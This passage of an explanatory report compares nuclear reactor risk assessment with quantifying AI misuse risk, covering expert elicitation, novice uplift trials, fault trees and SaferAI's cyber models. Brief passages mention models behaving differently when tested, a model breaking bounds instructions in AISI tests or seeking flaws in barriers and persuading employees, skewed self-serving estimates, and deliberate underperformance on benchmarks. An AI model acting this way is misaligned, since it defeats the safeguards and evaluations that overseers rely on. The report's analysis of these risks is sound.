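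This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't produce a probability. No experiment shows that a program written to these standards fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini criticise aviation on similar grounds. Aviation's software standard set no numerical requirement for errors because no available method could support one, and it gave guidelines for good practice instead. They accept that good practice helps, but think it provides far less assurance than the most demanding requirements call for. Britain's figure of one in 10,000 is more modest and partly testable, yet it still depends on regulators' judgement about how much reliability to credit for a given amount of care.

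### A trained model in place of a program

AI developers could adopt the rule on claims most easily, because it requires only that they claim no more than their evidence supports. But a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands is useful for a reactor because demands are rare. A protection system that has to act once a year would fail once in 10,000 years, while an AI system that handles a billion requests a day would fail 100,000 times a day at the same rate.

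Evidence about development carries over less well to AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, states that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour. Without one, a reviewer can't check each stage of development against the one before. The lack of a specification also helps explain why AI testers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, since Butler and Finelli call software correct or incorrect only relative to its specification.

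Reviewers could still examine a developer's training data, records and tests. They could not do the equivalent of static analysis, which depends on reading code that somebody wrote for a particular purpose. A programmer can also fix a fault by correcting one line and see which other lines depend on it, but further training adjusts many weights at once and may change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

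Statistical testing works for a model with a narrow job. If a frozen model only has to judge whether photographs of pipes show cracks, testers can collect representative photographs, have experts label them and run 46,000 tests in a day. A general-purpose assistant meets almost none of ONR's conditions. Its mix of requests changes with its users, it may keep notes between tasks so that each one starts in a different state, and for many requests testers have no oracle for judging whether the answer was acceptable. Models that recognise tests may also behave differently in them, as earlier examples suggest.

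Adelard's advice to ONR, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems within the UK* (2026), ranks the risk of using AI in a plant by how much the AI can do on its own, how much its failure would affect safety functions, and whether anyone would notice the failure. The ranking leaves out how often the AI fails, because that may be hard to determine, particularly when inputs are unlike its training data. Adelard also accepts that some safety-critical uses may not be feasible.

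### Whether a simpler safeguard could carry the claim

Perhaps nobody needs a failure rate for the AI model. Sizewell B's designers claimed little reliability for the computer and more for the simple hardware beside it. An AI developer could likewise claim little for the model and more for simple safeguards around it.

This works when the harm can only happen through a channel that a simple device can block. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices, and a short, separate program that the agent can't alter refuses any payment above $10,000 and any after the twentieth each day. The agent can't lose more than $200,000 a day through this route, whatever goes wrong inside the model. Engineers can read and test the payment program thoroughly, and the claim about losses depends only on that program. Cutting an agent off from the internet works similarly.

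Such a limit has to be a real barrier, because an instruction to stay within bounds is just another input to the model. GPT-6 Astra sometimes broke such an instruction in AISI's tests. A capable model might also look for a flaw in the barrier or persuade an employee to make the payment, so figures from nuclear hardware would be too optimistic for this barrier.

A thermostat can detect heat, but no simple device can judge the ordinary text through which AI can cause many harms. A filter has to understand the subject and the conversation to tell whether an answer about growing bacteria would help a student or an attacker, so in practice it has to be another trained model. Its developer may have trained it on data similar to the first model's, so a request in an unfamiliar format could make both fail, as a hard input can make several versions of a program fail. Nobody could then safely multiply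 the two failure rates to estimate how often both would fail.

Adelard also describes "plausible but wrong" failures, which ordinary monitors can't detect and a human supervisor may miss. Limiting who may ask about dangerous subjects would be a simpler check, but it depends on how well the developer verifies people's identities and intentions.

A simple safeguard can support a numerical safety claim for some harms, but protection against others depends on the complex system alone. Sizewell B relied on its computer alone only for the least likely faults, whereas frontier AI would rely on the complex system alone for some of the harms people fear most, such as help with biological weapons.

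## Using expert judgement where data is missing

When neither records nor tests can supply a probability, experts have to estimate it. British regulators do this when they credit a carefully made protection system with one failure in 10,000 demands. Reactor risk analysts do it for much of what happens after the fuel starts to melt, because too few cores have melted to show how often a containment holds. Experts also have to estimate earthquake risk, because a shock strong enough to wreck a plant in the eastern United States may come once in many thousands of years, and written records there cover only a few centuries.

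### How the NRC questioned its experts

The fullest attempt to collect expert judgements openly is the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990), a study of five American nuclear plants. It took almost five years and cost $17 million. Reviewers had criticised how the first draft used experts, so the staff adopted a formal procedure for the second.

Analysts chose 28 questions that mattered to the total risk, had very uncertain answers and lacked widely accepted data. These included how often the seals on a main coolant pump would fail, how much hydrogen a melting core would produce, and whether molten fuel would burn through the steel containment wall at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Seven panels considered the questions, each with three to ten people from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors.

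Specialists in decision analysis first trained the experts. They explained how people misjudge probabilities, especially by being overconfident, and set practice questions with known answers from almanacs. The panels then heard the evidence, often over several days, and each expert had one to four months to work on the questions. At a final meeting, the experts explained their methods to one another but kept their numbers private, because people tend to move towards the group's view. An interviewer and a technical analyst then usually questioned each expert separately. The staff turned the answers into probability distributions, had the experts check them, and averaged them with equal weights.

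Suppose three experts put the chance that a containment fails early at 1, 10 and 40 percent. Weighting them equally gives an average of 17 percent. The average doesn't settle their disagreement, but the full distribution at least shows it. The NRC warned that its final distributions for core damage and risk were subjective because so many of the inputs were.

### What the reviewers made of it

*Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3* (Taylor, 1991) gave the NRC commissioners the reviewers' comments and the staff's replies. An NRC-appointed committee under Herbert Kouts called the disciplined use of experts an important advance. It reasoned that safety studies are full of engineering judgement that readers can't see, and that a formal procedure forces analysts to show it.

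Kouts's review committee thought the panels had too many analysts and too few engineers with practical experience. It worried that a different panel might give different answers, and the staff agreed. It also found that analysts had sometimes used experts where a calculation would have been better. For example, experts judged that cooling equipment would fail 70 to 80 percent of the time once the surrounding temperature exceeded its rated limit, but nobody had modelled how hot the equipment would get. Some questions changed after the interviews, and the staff adjusted the experts' answers to fit. The staff replied that they had discussed nearly all these changes with the experts.

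The advisory committee objected that most panel members came from the NRC or its contractors. The staff answered that the study had funded 30 percent of the experts, other NRC projects 45 percent and industry 25 percent. By that count, the NRC had funded three-quarters of the experts, which tends to support the committee's objection.

The advisory committee's most serious criticism was that "with insufficient information there can be no experts". It wanted readers to treat the results for what happens after a core melts as highly uncertain, in both the averages and the uncertainty ranges. If the experts all lack the same piece of knowledge, their ranges will be too narrow, and interviewing them well won't fix that.

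The reviewers also disagreed about whether the study showed that the plants met the safety goals. A committee of the American Nuclear Society concluded that it did for all five. Kouts's committee urged caution in comparing the results with the goals and in relying on any core damage estimate much below one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The cautious view seems better, since the study analysed earthquakes and fires at only two of the plants.

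### Two answers on earthquakes

For those two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom, the NRC had two estimates of how often strong earthquakes would occur. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced one for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, produced the other. Both had asked panels of experts to interpret the available data for every plant site east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC staff considered the two estimates equally valid and published a set of results for each.

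At Surry, the mean core damage frequency from earthquakes was about 12 in 100,000 per reactor-year using the Livermore panel's estimates and 2.5 in 100,000 using the EPRI panel's. Fires and failures inside the plant added about 5 in 100,000. Surry's total was therefore about 17 in 100,000 with Livermore's estimates, which missed the familiar target of 10 in 100,000, and about 7.5 in 100,000 with EPRI's, which met it.

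At Peach Bottom the two means for earthquakes differed by a factor of about 25, but the medians differed by only about six. Averages of expert opinion behave like this because one high estimate can dominate them. If four experts put a rate at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the equal-weight average is

(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 = 0.000208

or about 2 in 10,000, which is 20 times what four of the five believe. A median would ignore the fifth expert, who may be the one who is right.

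The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up a committee to sort out such differences. It reported in 1997 that many of the main pitfalls in these studies were procedural rather than technical, meaning that part of the gap came from how the organisers had questioned the experts and combined their answers.

### Scoring experts on known answers

One remedy is to test how good each expert is at estimating. Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time. An organiser can check this by asking each expert for 90 percent ranges on quantities that the organiser knows and the expert doesn't. A well-calibrated expert's ranges will miss the true value about one time in ten. Such an expert would miss four or more out of ten only about 1.3 percent of the time, so that many misses is good evidence of overconfidence.

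A good scoring rule rewards narrow ranges as well as calibration, because an expert who always answers "between one in a billion and one" is never wrong but tells us nothing useful. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on both counts. The NRC used its almanac questions only for training and weighted all experts equally, on the grounds that this simple method had performed best in many studies. Researchers still argue about that, partly because skill with almanac questions may not carry over to questions about molten fuel.

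Neither method can confirm an expert's estimates of very rare events. By the 3/N rule, showing that events an expert rates at one in 10,000 happen no more often than that would take about 30,000 such estimates, with none of the events occurring.

### What AI risk models ask of experts

A model of AI-enabled attacks needs values for how many people will attempt an attack, how often each will try, their chance of success at each step, and how much damage they will do, both with and without the AI system. Researchers have already used experts' estimates to supply these values in some cyber risk models.

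Benchmark scores can't directly replace the missing data. Jackson and colleagues report wide agreement that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and are little help in estimating how likely or harmful its use would be. Tests run under controlled conditions, while real attackers adapt, make mistakes and face defenders. So modellers ask experts to judge how much a model with a given score would raise the chance of success at a particular step of an attack.

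Jackson and colleagues think this reliance on experts is partly a way to make up for weak tests, and warn that it can move the uncertainty into the experts' opinions. Suitable experts are also scarce, because they need to understand both AI and the attack in question. As more attackers use AI, there will be fewer records of how they perform without it. Eventually, the only way to measure the difference AI makes may be to recruit people and give AI to half of them.

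### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, ran it in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. A few months earlier, OpenAI's o3, a large language model (LLM), had beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether that skill would help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

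The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, both groups attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the graders didn't know which group had produced each sample.

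Four people in the AI group finished all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). So few successes are weak evidence of whether AI helped or hindered. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, the clearest case, 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

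The trial gives a measured estimate of uplift, which until then had been largely a matter of opinion. In the earlier invented example of a thousand would-be attackers a year, the AI system tripled each attacker's chance of success and added one attack every 50 years. If it instead multiplied that chance by 1.42, it would add one attack about every 240 years, and at 2.62 it would add one every 62 years. At 0.74 it would prevent one about every 385 years. One of the best experiments in the field therefore leaves it uncertain whether the effect is harmful, although the researchers put the chance that AI helps at about 85 percent. The calculation also assumes that uplift on a typical laboratory task equals uplift on a whole attack, which the trial did not test.

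### Why the trial and the benchmarks disagree

Experts write benchmark questions in expert vocabulary. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the AI group asked for supplies sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle cells.

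Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable study with computer-based tasks instead of laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices had up to 13 hours on the hardest problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so its lower end is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory interval. An analyst who needs an uplift figure for biology could defend 1.4 for a step done at the bench or 4.2 for one done on a computer.

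The laboratory trial may understate what a determined person could do. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, one of the trial's organisers notes that many participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that other developers could take months to build tools that make it more useful. But the trial was also easier in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and the participants never had to join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figure as a worst case.

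Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls its result a "snapshot". Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The METR account proposes repeating such trials perhaps twice a year, to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each release. Repeat trials would help only where a developer can still tighten safeguards afterwards, which it can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download.

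### How forecasters have done

The trial also gave researchers a rare chance to score predictions about AI and biological risk. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many participants would finish the three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

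| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about the work and did worst, although the groups were small and the ranking could be partly luck. They may have forgotten how hard their own skills were to learn. Yet their two medians imply that AI multiplies success by 1.3, which matches the statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks (1.32), while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists were therefore the better source for the multiplier, though the superforecasters were much better for the success rate itself.

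By contrast, forecasters have underestimated how quickly the models themselves would improve. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median date for an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among AI experts, but it happened in July 2025. In another of its surveys, most biology experts expected no model to match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but tests soon showed that one already had. So experts have underestimated how well models would score and overestimated what beginners would do with them. These errors might partly cancel out in a risk model, but no analyst could rely on that.

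Nobody can yet score forecasts of the harm itself. Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. If the limit were one in 1,000, many respondents would put the risk above it and many below.

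After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. The range of answers also narrowed considerably. But by then the forecasters had seen one another's predictions, which the NRC's organisers had taken care to prevent, so some of the new agreement may be due to conformity.

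### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers have asked language models for estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues review the tests so far, which have had mixed results. One group found that models can supply reasonable starting distributions for statistical predictions, for example in medicine, and that people can improve these distributions by describing what they know in ordinary words. Another found that the models' estimates were informative but favoured well-documented subjects and varied from one model to another. In a study of cyber risk, the estimates were consistent and moved in sensible directions, but nobody has shown that the values are accurate.

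Jackson and colleagues object that an AI model used to estimate risk closely resembles the model it is assessing. A model that overestimates how much written advice helps a beginner in a laboratory would probably make the same mistake when estimating the risk from another model trained on similar text. A more capable model might detect what its estimate is for and skew it. Officials may also distrust such estimates, even where a model forecasts as well as people do.

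These objections don't rule the method out, and language models, unlike people, can answer thousands of practice questions cheaply. An organiser could therefore measure a model's calibration much more precisely than a virologist's. The questions would have to concern events after the model's training, or the answers might be in its training data. The next laboratory trial would be a good test if someone collects the models' predictions before it starts.

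## Combining the parts into one number

A probability from records, tests or experts describes only one part of an accident. To estimate how often the whole accident will happen, analysts have to combine the probabilities of its parts, and they need to know whether one failure makes another more likely. Reactor analysts combine the probabilities with event trees and fault trees.

### An event tree for a blackout

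A hypothetical reactor loses grid power once in 20 years. When that happens it shuts down immediately, but the fuel still gives off heat, and the main cooling pumps need electricity. Either of two diesel generators can supply enough. If both fail, one pump can still run on the reactor's own steam, with batteries powering its controls for four hours. If that pump fails too, the crew has about an hour before the fuel overheats.

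The values in this example are invented. Each generator fails 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, so both fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed. The steam-driven pump fails one time in 20. The grid is still down after an hour in half of all outages, and after four hours in one in ten. The event tree starts from the loss of grid power and branches at each of these points. The table follows the branches over 40 million reactor-years, so that every figure is a whole number. In that time the plant loses grid power 2 million times.

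| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Grid back in time | Result | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 1,999,800 |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | Safe | 171 |
| Both fail | Works | No | Core damage | 19 |
| Both fail | Fails | Yes | Safe | 5 |
| Both fail | Fails | No | Core damage | 5 |

Core damage occurs 24 times, or 6 times in 10 million reactor-years. That is less than 1 percent of the target of one in 10,000 reactor-years, but a blackout is only one of many events that can start an accident.

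The probability at each branch depends on what has already happened. The grid comes back in time in 90 percent of cases if the steam-driven pump works, but in only 50 percent if it fails, because the crew then has one hour instead of four.

### A fault tree for the generators

The event tree needs a probability that both generators fail, which analysts calculate with a fault tree. The fault tree starts from "no power from either generator" and works backward to the causes. Both generators have to fail, so the first junction is an AND gate, where analysts multiply probabilities. Below it, each generator has an OR gate, where they add probabilities, because any one of several faults is enough. The generator may not start, may stop while running, or may be out for repairs. The industry rates quoted earlier give 9.1 failures per 1,000 for a four-hour run, and repairs add more, so 1 percent is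 a reasonable round figure for each generator.

Suppose both generators draw fuel from one tank, and the fuel is bad on one demand in 1,000. Bad fuel stops both generators at once, so it is wrong to total the failure probability for each generator (1.1 percent) and multiply the two totals, which gives 1.2 in 10,000. PRA software avoids this error by finding the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that cause the failure. The two cut sets here are a separate fault in each generator (1 in 10,000) and bad fuel (10 in 10,000). Together they give 11 in 10,000, about nine times the first answer.

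### Failures with a shared cause

An analyst can find a shared tank on a drawing, but other shared causes are harder to see in advance, such as a design flaw in both generators or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency pumps for the steam generators started as designed, but someone had left valves shut on both lines, so no water got through for eight minutes.

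Analysts allow for such common-cause failures with a correction based on past experience. The simplest version assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures, written β, disables all the similar parts at once. If each of two generators fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1 percent and β at 5 percent, the shared failures contribute 5 in 10,000 and the independent ones 0.9 in 10,000. The total of 5.9 in 10,000 is about six times the figure for independent generators. Core damage in the event tree also becomes about six times as frequent, at 3.5 per million reactor-years.

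The shared failures make up 85 percent of that total although they are only 5 percent of each generator's failures. Adding a third generator hardly helps:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two generators fail | All of three generators fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 2.0 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 5.9 in 10,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10.8 in 10,000 | 10.0 in 10,000 |

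If the generators fail independently, adding a third cuts the risk a hundredfold. If 5 percent of failures have a shared cause, it cuts the risk by only about 15 percent, and the plant would gain more from a generator of a different make in a different building. Common-cause failure therefore often dominates the estimated risk of a plant with good backups. The simple formula somewhat exaggerates this effect when there are three or more parts, because a shared cause may disable only two of them. Analysts usually use a more detailed version that allows for this.

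Analysts working for the NRC estimate the share by reading failure reports from American plants and looking for similar parts that failed close together for the same reason. Many cases are ambiguous. A crew may find the same cracked component in two generators when only one has stopped working, or the second failure may come weeks after the first. The analysts therefore weight each case by how badly each part was affected, how close together the failures were, and how sure they are that the cause was the same.

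There is little evidence about shared-cause failures, even for common equipment. If 5 percent of the emergency generators' 136 failed starts between 2006 and 2020 had a shared cause, that is about seven failures, or three or four incidents in which two generators failed together. Reclassifying one incident would change the estimate by more than a quarter. Pooling records from different kinds of equipment helps somewhat, but analysts then have to assume that pump failures and generator failures have shared causes about equally often. The fraction of failures with a shared cause matters most to the blackout estimate, and it is much less certain than the failure rate of a single generator.

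### Carrying the uncertainty through

Since every input has a range, the total has one too. Analysts estimate it with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

When parts share the same uncertain failure probability, each draw should use one value for all of them. Suppose analysts think a generator's failure probability is either 0.5 or 1.5 percent, with equal chances. If two generators are the same model, they have the same probability, so both fail either 0.25 or 2.25 times in 10,000, for an average of 1.25. An analyst who drew a separate value for each generator would get an average of 1.0. The gap is small here, but it grows with the width of the range and the number of parts. AI risk models have wide ranges and may have a dozen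 steps.

### From an attack scenario to a yearly loss

The most complete published attempt to do the same for AI comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe six steps for turning a scenario into a simulated yearly harm. They intend the method for cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

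They first choose the scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, and their lists for cyber attacks give 560 combinations. They keep those that are plausible, that have often happened, or where AI seems likely to help.

The second step breaks each scenario into four factors, which multiply to give the expected yearly harm:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

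Suppose, with invented values, that ten gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $300,000. The expected harm is $3 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 8 percent, the expected harm rises to $9.6 million a year. The modellers break the chance of success down into the steps of the attack until an expert could estimate each step.

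In the third step, they estimate the risk without AI from crime statistics, incident reports and expert review. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with their stated reasons. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though this was only one test of one expert.

They then choose measurements of AI capability to link to each factor. In practice they use benchmark scores, because incident reports are scarce and trials with people are expensive and quickly go out of date. They look for benchmarks with realistic tasks on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

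The fifth step uses expert estimates. For each factor, experts see about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty. They estimate, for each task, what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve tasks up to that difficulty but no harder. These estimates link any benchmark score to a level of risk, including scores that no system has reached yet.

The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's ranges. This matters for the same reason as with the generators. Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and one expert gives each step a 20 percent chance while another gives each 60 percent. Averaging their estimates step by step gives 40 percent per step, and so a 1 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. Multiplying each expert's own estimates gives 0.03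 and 7.8 percent, which average 3.9 percent. That average better reflects what the experts believe.

### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. The last column of the table shows how the paper's estimate of yearly economic damage changes when attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI systems of October 2025.

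| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated damage with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Smaller firms and banks | Phishing, then altering a real invoice | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Buying passwords, stealing data, extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Smaller firms | Phishing to steal passwords for resale | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
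| Crime syndicate | Smaller firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state-level group | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state-level group | Major electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top state cyber unit | Defence contractors | Espionage | Lower |

The capability scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of them. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and the best system, OpenAI's Codex with its o3 model, scored 12.5 percent. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, although the largest estimated rise is in phishing, a gap Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

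Some of the starting values also depend on long chains of assumptions. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the modellers had to estimate the number of criminal groups. One ransomware operator, LockBit, had 193 affiliates at its peak. The modellers assumed that the three largest operators have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each, for a total of 700, and that about a third of these are teams of the right size. After narrowing the number further, they chose 10 groups as the most likely value, with a range from 1 to 40.

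Their models show which steps limit the attacker. In the same scenario, without AI, the chance of success is 70 percent for gaining greater control of a computer, 65 percent for moving across the network, 80 percent for carrying out the encryption, and about 30 percent for getting the victim to pay. The product is about 11 percent. If AI made the first three steps certain, the product would rise to about 30 percent, less than triple, because payment depends mostly on the victim's finances and backups.

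The damage estimates rise for seven of the nine scenarios when attackers get today's AI, and rise again if attackers have a system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explains the increases, and attempts per attacker is never the largest. For the other two scenarios, the estimated risk falls with today's AI, which is odd, since an attacker could choose not to use it. One explanation given is that unreliable tools could mislead skilled attackers, and the other is statistical.

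For factors with no natural upper limit, such as damage, the models use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the starting range for damage runs from 0 to 80, with 10 most likely and a mean of 20. The estimate with AI has a narrower range, from 6 to 18, with 12 most likely. The estimator thinks AI makes the typical attack worse, yet the mean falls by 40 percent, to 12, because the estimator forgot about the worst cases. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in their results.

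Nine human experts worked through only the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, making up to 50 estimates each. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results. On the one scenario that both people and the model estimated, their probabilities agreed within 6 percent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also predicted a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger than the model predicted. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

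The mean of the human estimates was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, so a few very high estimates account for much of the single number a decision-maker would see.

### One skill or five hurdles

Touzet and colleagues observe that public attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect how one event's probability depends on another's. An attack of five steps, each with a 30 percent chance of success, shows how much this can matter. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.24 percent of the time (0.3 to the fifth power). If one skill governs all five, so that an attacker who can do one can do them all, it succeeds 30 percent of the time, over 120 times as often.

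Now suppose AI raises each step to 50 percent:

| | Each step at 30% | Each step at 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0.24% | 3.1% | 13-fold |
| One skill governs all | 30% | 50% | 1.7-fold |

An analyst who wrongly assumes that the steps of an attack are independent will greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed and greatly overestimate the factor by which AI raises that rate. The analyst will also underestimate how many successes AI adds, which is about 3 per 100 attempts if the steps are independent and 20 if one skill governs them all. A developer could therefore report a 13-fold increase and still understate the extra harm.

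Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has succeeded at the step before, rather than assuming the steps are independent. Multiplying such conditional probabilities is correct in principle, but the result depends on whether experts can estimate them. Suppose 20 percent of attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 15 percent of the time. The average for any one step is 30 percent. But most of the unskilled attackers drop out early, so the chances for the five steps in order are 30, 60, 83, 89 and 90 percent, and the attack succeeds 12 percent of the time. An expert who thought about each step separately could easily write 30 percent five times, which gives a 0.24 percent chance of success, about 50 times too low.

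The real effect is probably smaller in the cyber models, because each scenario specifies the type of attacker, which removes much of the variation in skill. Conditioning every step on a benchmark score removes some more. But some shared causes remain. Murray and colleagues note that the models don't capture how a higher chance of success would attract more attackers.

They also identify a shared cause that could outweigh every other input. The models treat benchmark scores as accurate, but if testers failed to draw out what an AI system can do, or the system deliberately performed badly, every score would be too low. If there is a one-in-five chance of this, and it would make the true risk ten times the estimate, the expected risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 times the estimate. Adding more scenarios wouldn't average the error out, because it affects all of them in the same direction, as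 bad fuel affects both generators.

### Working backward from a limit

One way to represent shared causes is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. In the example of skilled and unskilled attackers, an arrow would run from "skill" to each of the five steps. Evidence about any step then changes the estimate of skill. If an attacker succeeds at the first step, the chance that he is skilled rises from 20 to 60 percent, and his estimated chance of success at the remaining steps rises as well. The SaferAI models are Bayesian networks with benchmark scores at the top, although Murray and colleagues do not make clear whether the cyber versions include a separate point for skill.

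Jackson and colleagues compare this scenario-based approach with a second proposal, using a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. They see two advantages in such networks. The networks show explicitly how causes are connected, whereas some common methods in cybersecurity treat the factors as independent or nearly so. Analysts can also update the estimates as benchmark results, adversarial tests or incidents come in.

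A network can help set a threshold because the calculation can run backwards, from the acceptable harm to the conditions that would keep a system within it. Suppose, with invented values, that society will accept one successful attack in ten years and attackers make ten attempts a year, so each attempt can have at most a 1 percent chance of success. In the network with a skill point, the chance stays below 1 percent only if fewer than 1.7 percent of attackers perform at the skilled level. A developer can then ask whether an AI system would lift more than that share of attackers to the skilled level, and a trial with novices could help answer this.

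The answer depends on the structure of the network. With 1.7 percent skilled attackers, the average chance of success at each step is about 16 percent. If an analyst had left out skill and treated the steps as independent, the same 1 percent limit would have allowed a 40 percent chance at each step. Two analysts who agreed on the acceptable risk and the number of attempts could therefore set very different capability thresholds.

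Large networks are also hard to fill in. If ten yes-or-no causes affect an outcome, its complete table needs 1,024 probabilities, and few experts could supply them sensibly. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates and the computing needed for large networks as limitations. They treat the choice between the two approaches as an open research question and don't offer a complete risk model for any kind of attack.

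### What the modellers claim

The two SaferAI papers express different levels of confidence in their numbers. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write that ranges and simulation make it possible to state overall results with high confidence. Their example is a claim, made with 90 percent confidence, that an AI system with a certain benchmark score would bring expected damage above $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare such a claim with a risk threshold. But in the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They offer the results for comparisons, such as those used to decide which defences to strengthen first, and as figures that other experts can dispute.

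The second position fits the evidence better. Most of the estimates come from a language model whose answers on quantities differed from people's, and changing the shape of a range reversed the direction of a result. The comparisons are probably sounder than the dollar amounts, but the same change could distort them too.

The papers don't claim to measure total cyber risk, because the nine scenarios cover only part of it. They assume that attackers can get past an AI company's safeguards and don't model how defenders would use AI in response. Both simplifications tend to make the estimates too high, while missed scenarios and weak testing make them too low. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out.

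The simulated ranges describe how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm, but leave out how much the harm varies from year to year. If all the experts agree that an attack costing $1 billion has a one-in-100 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $10 million a year and the simulated range has zero width. Yet the harm in any given year is either nothing or $1 billion. A regulator who wanted to limit the chance of a billion-dollar loss would need a separate model of extreme events, which Murray and colleagues recommend but leave to later work.

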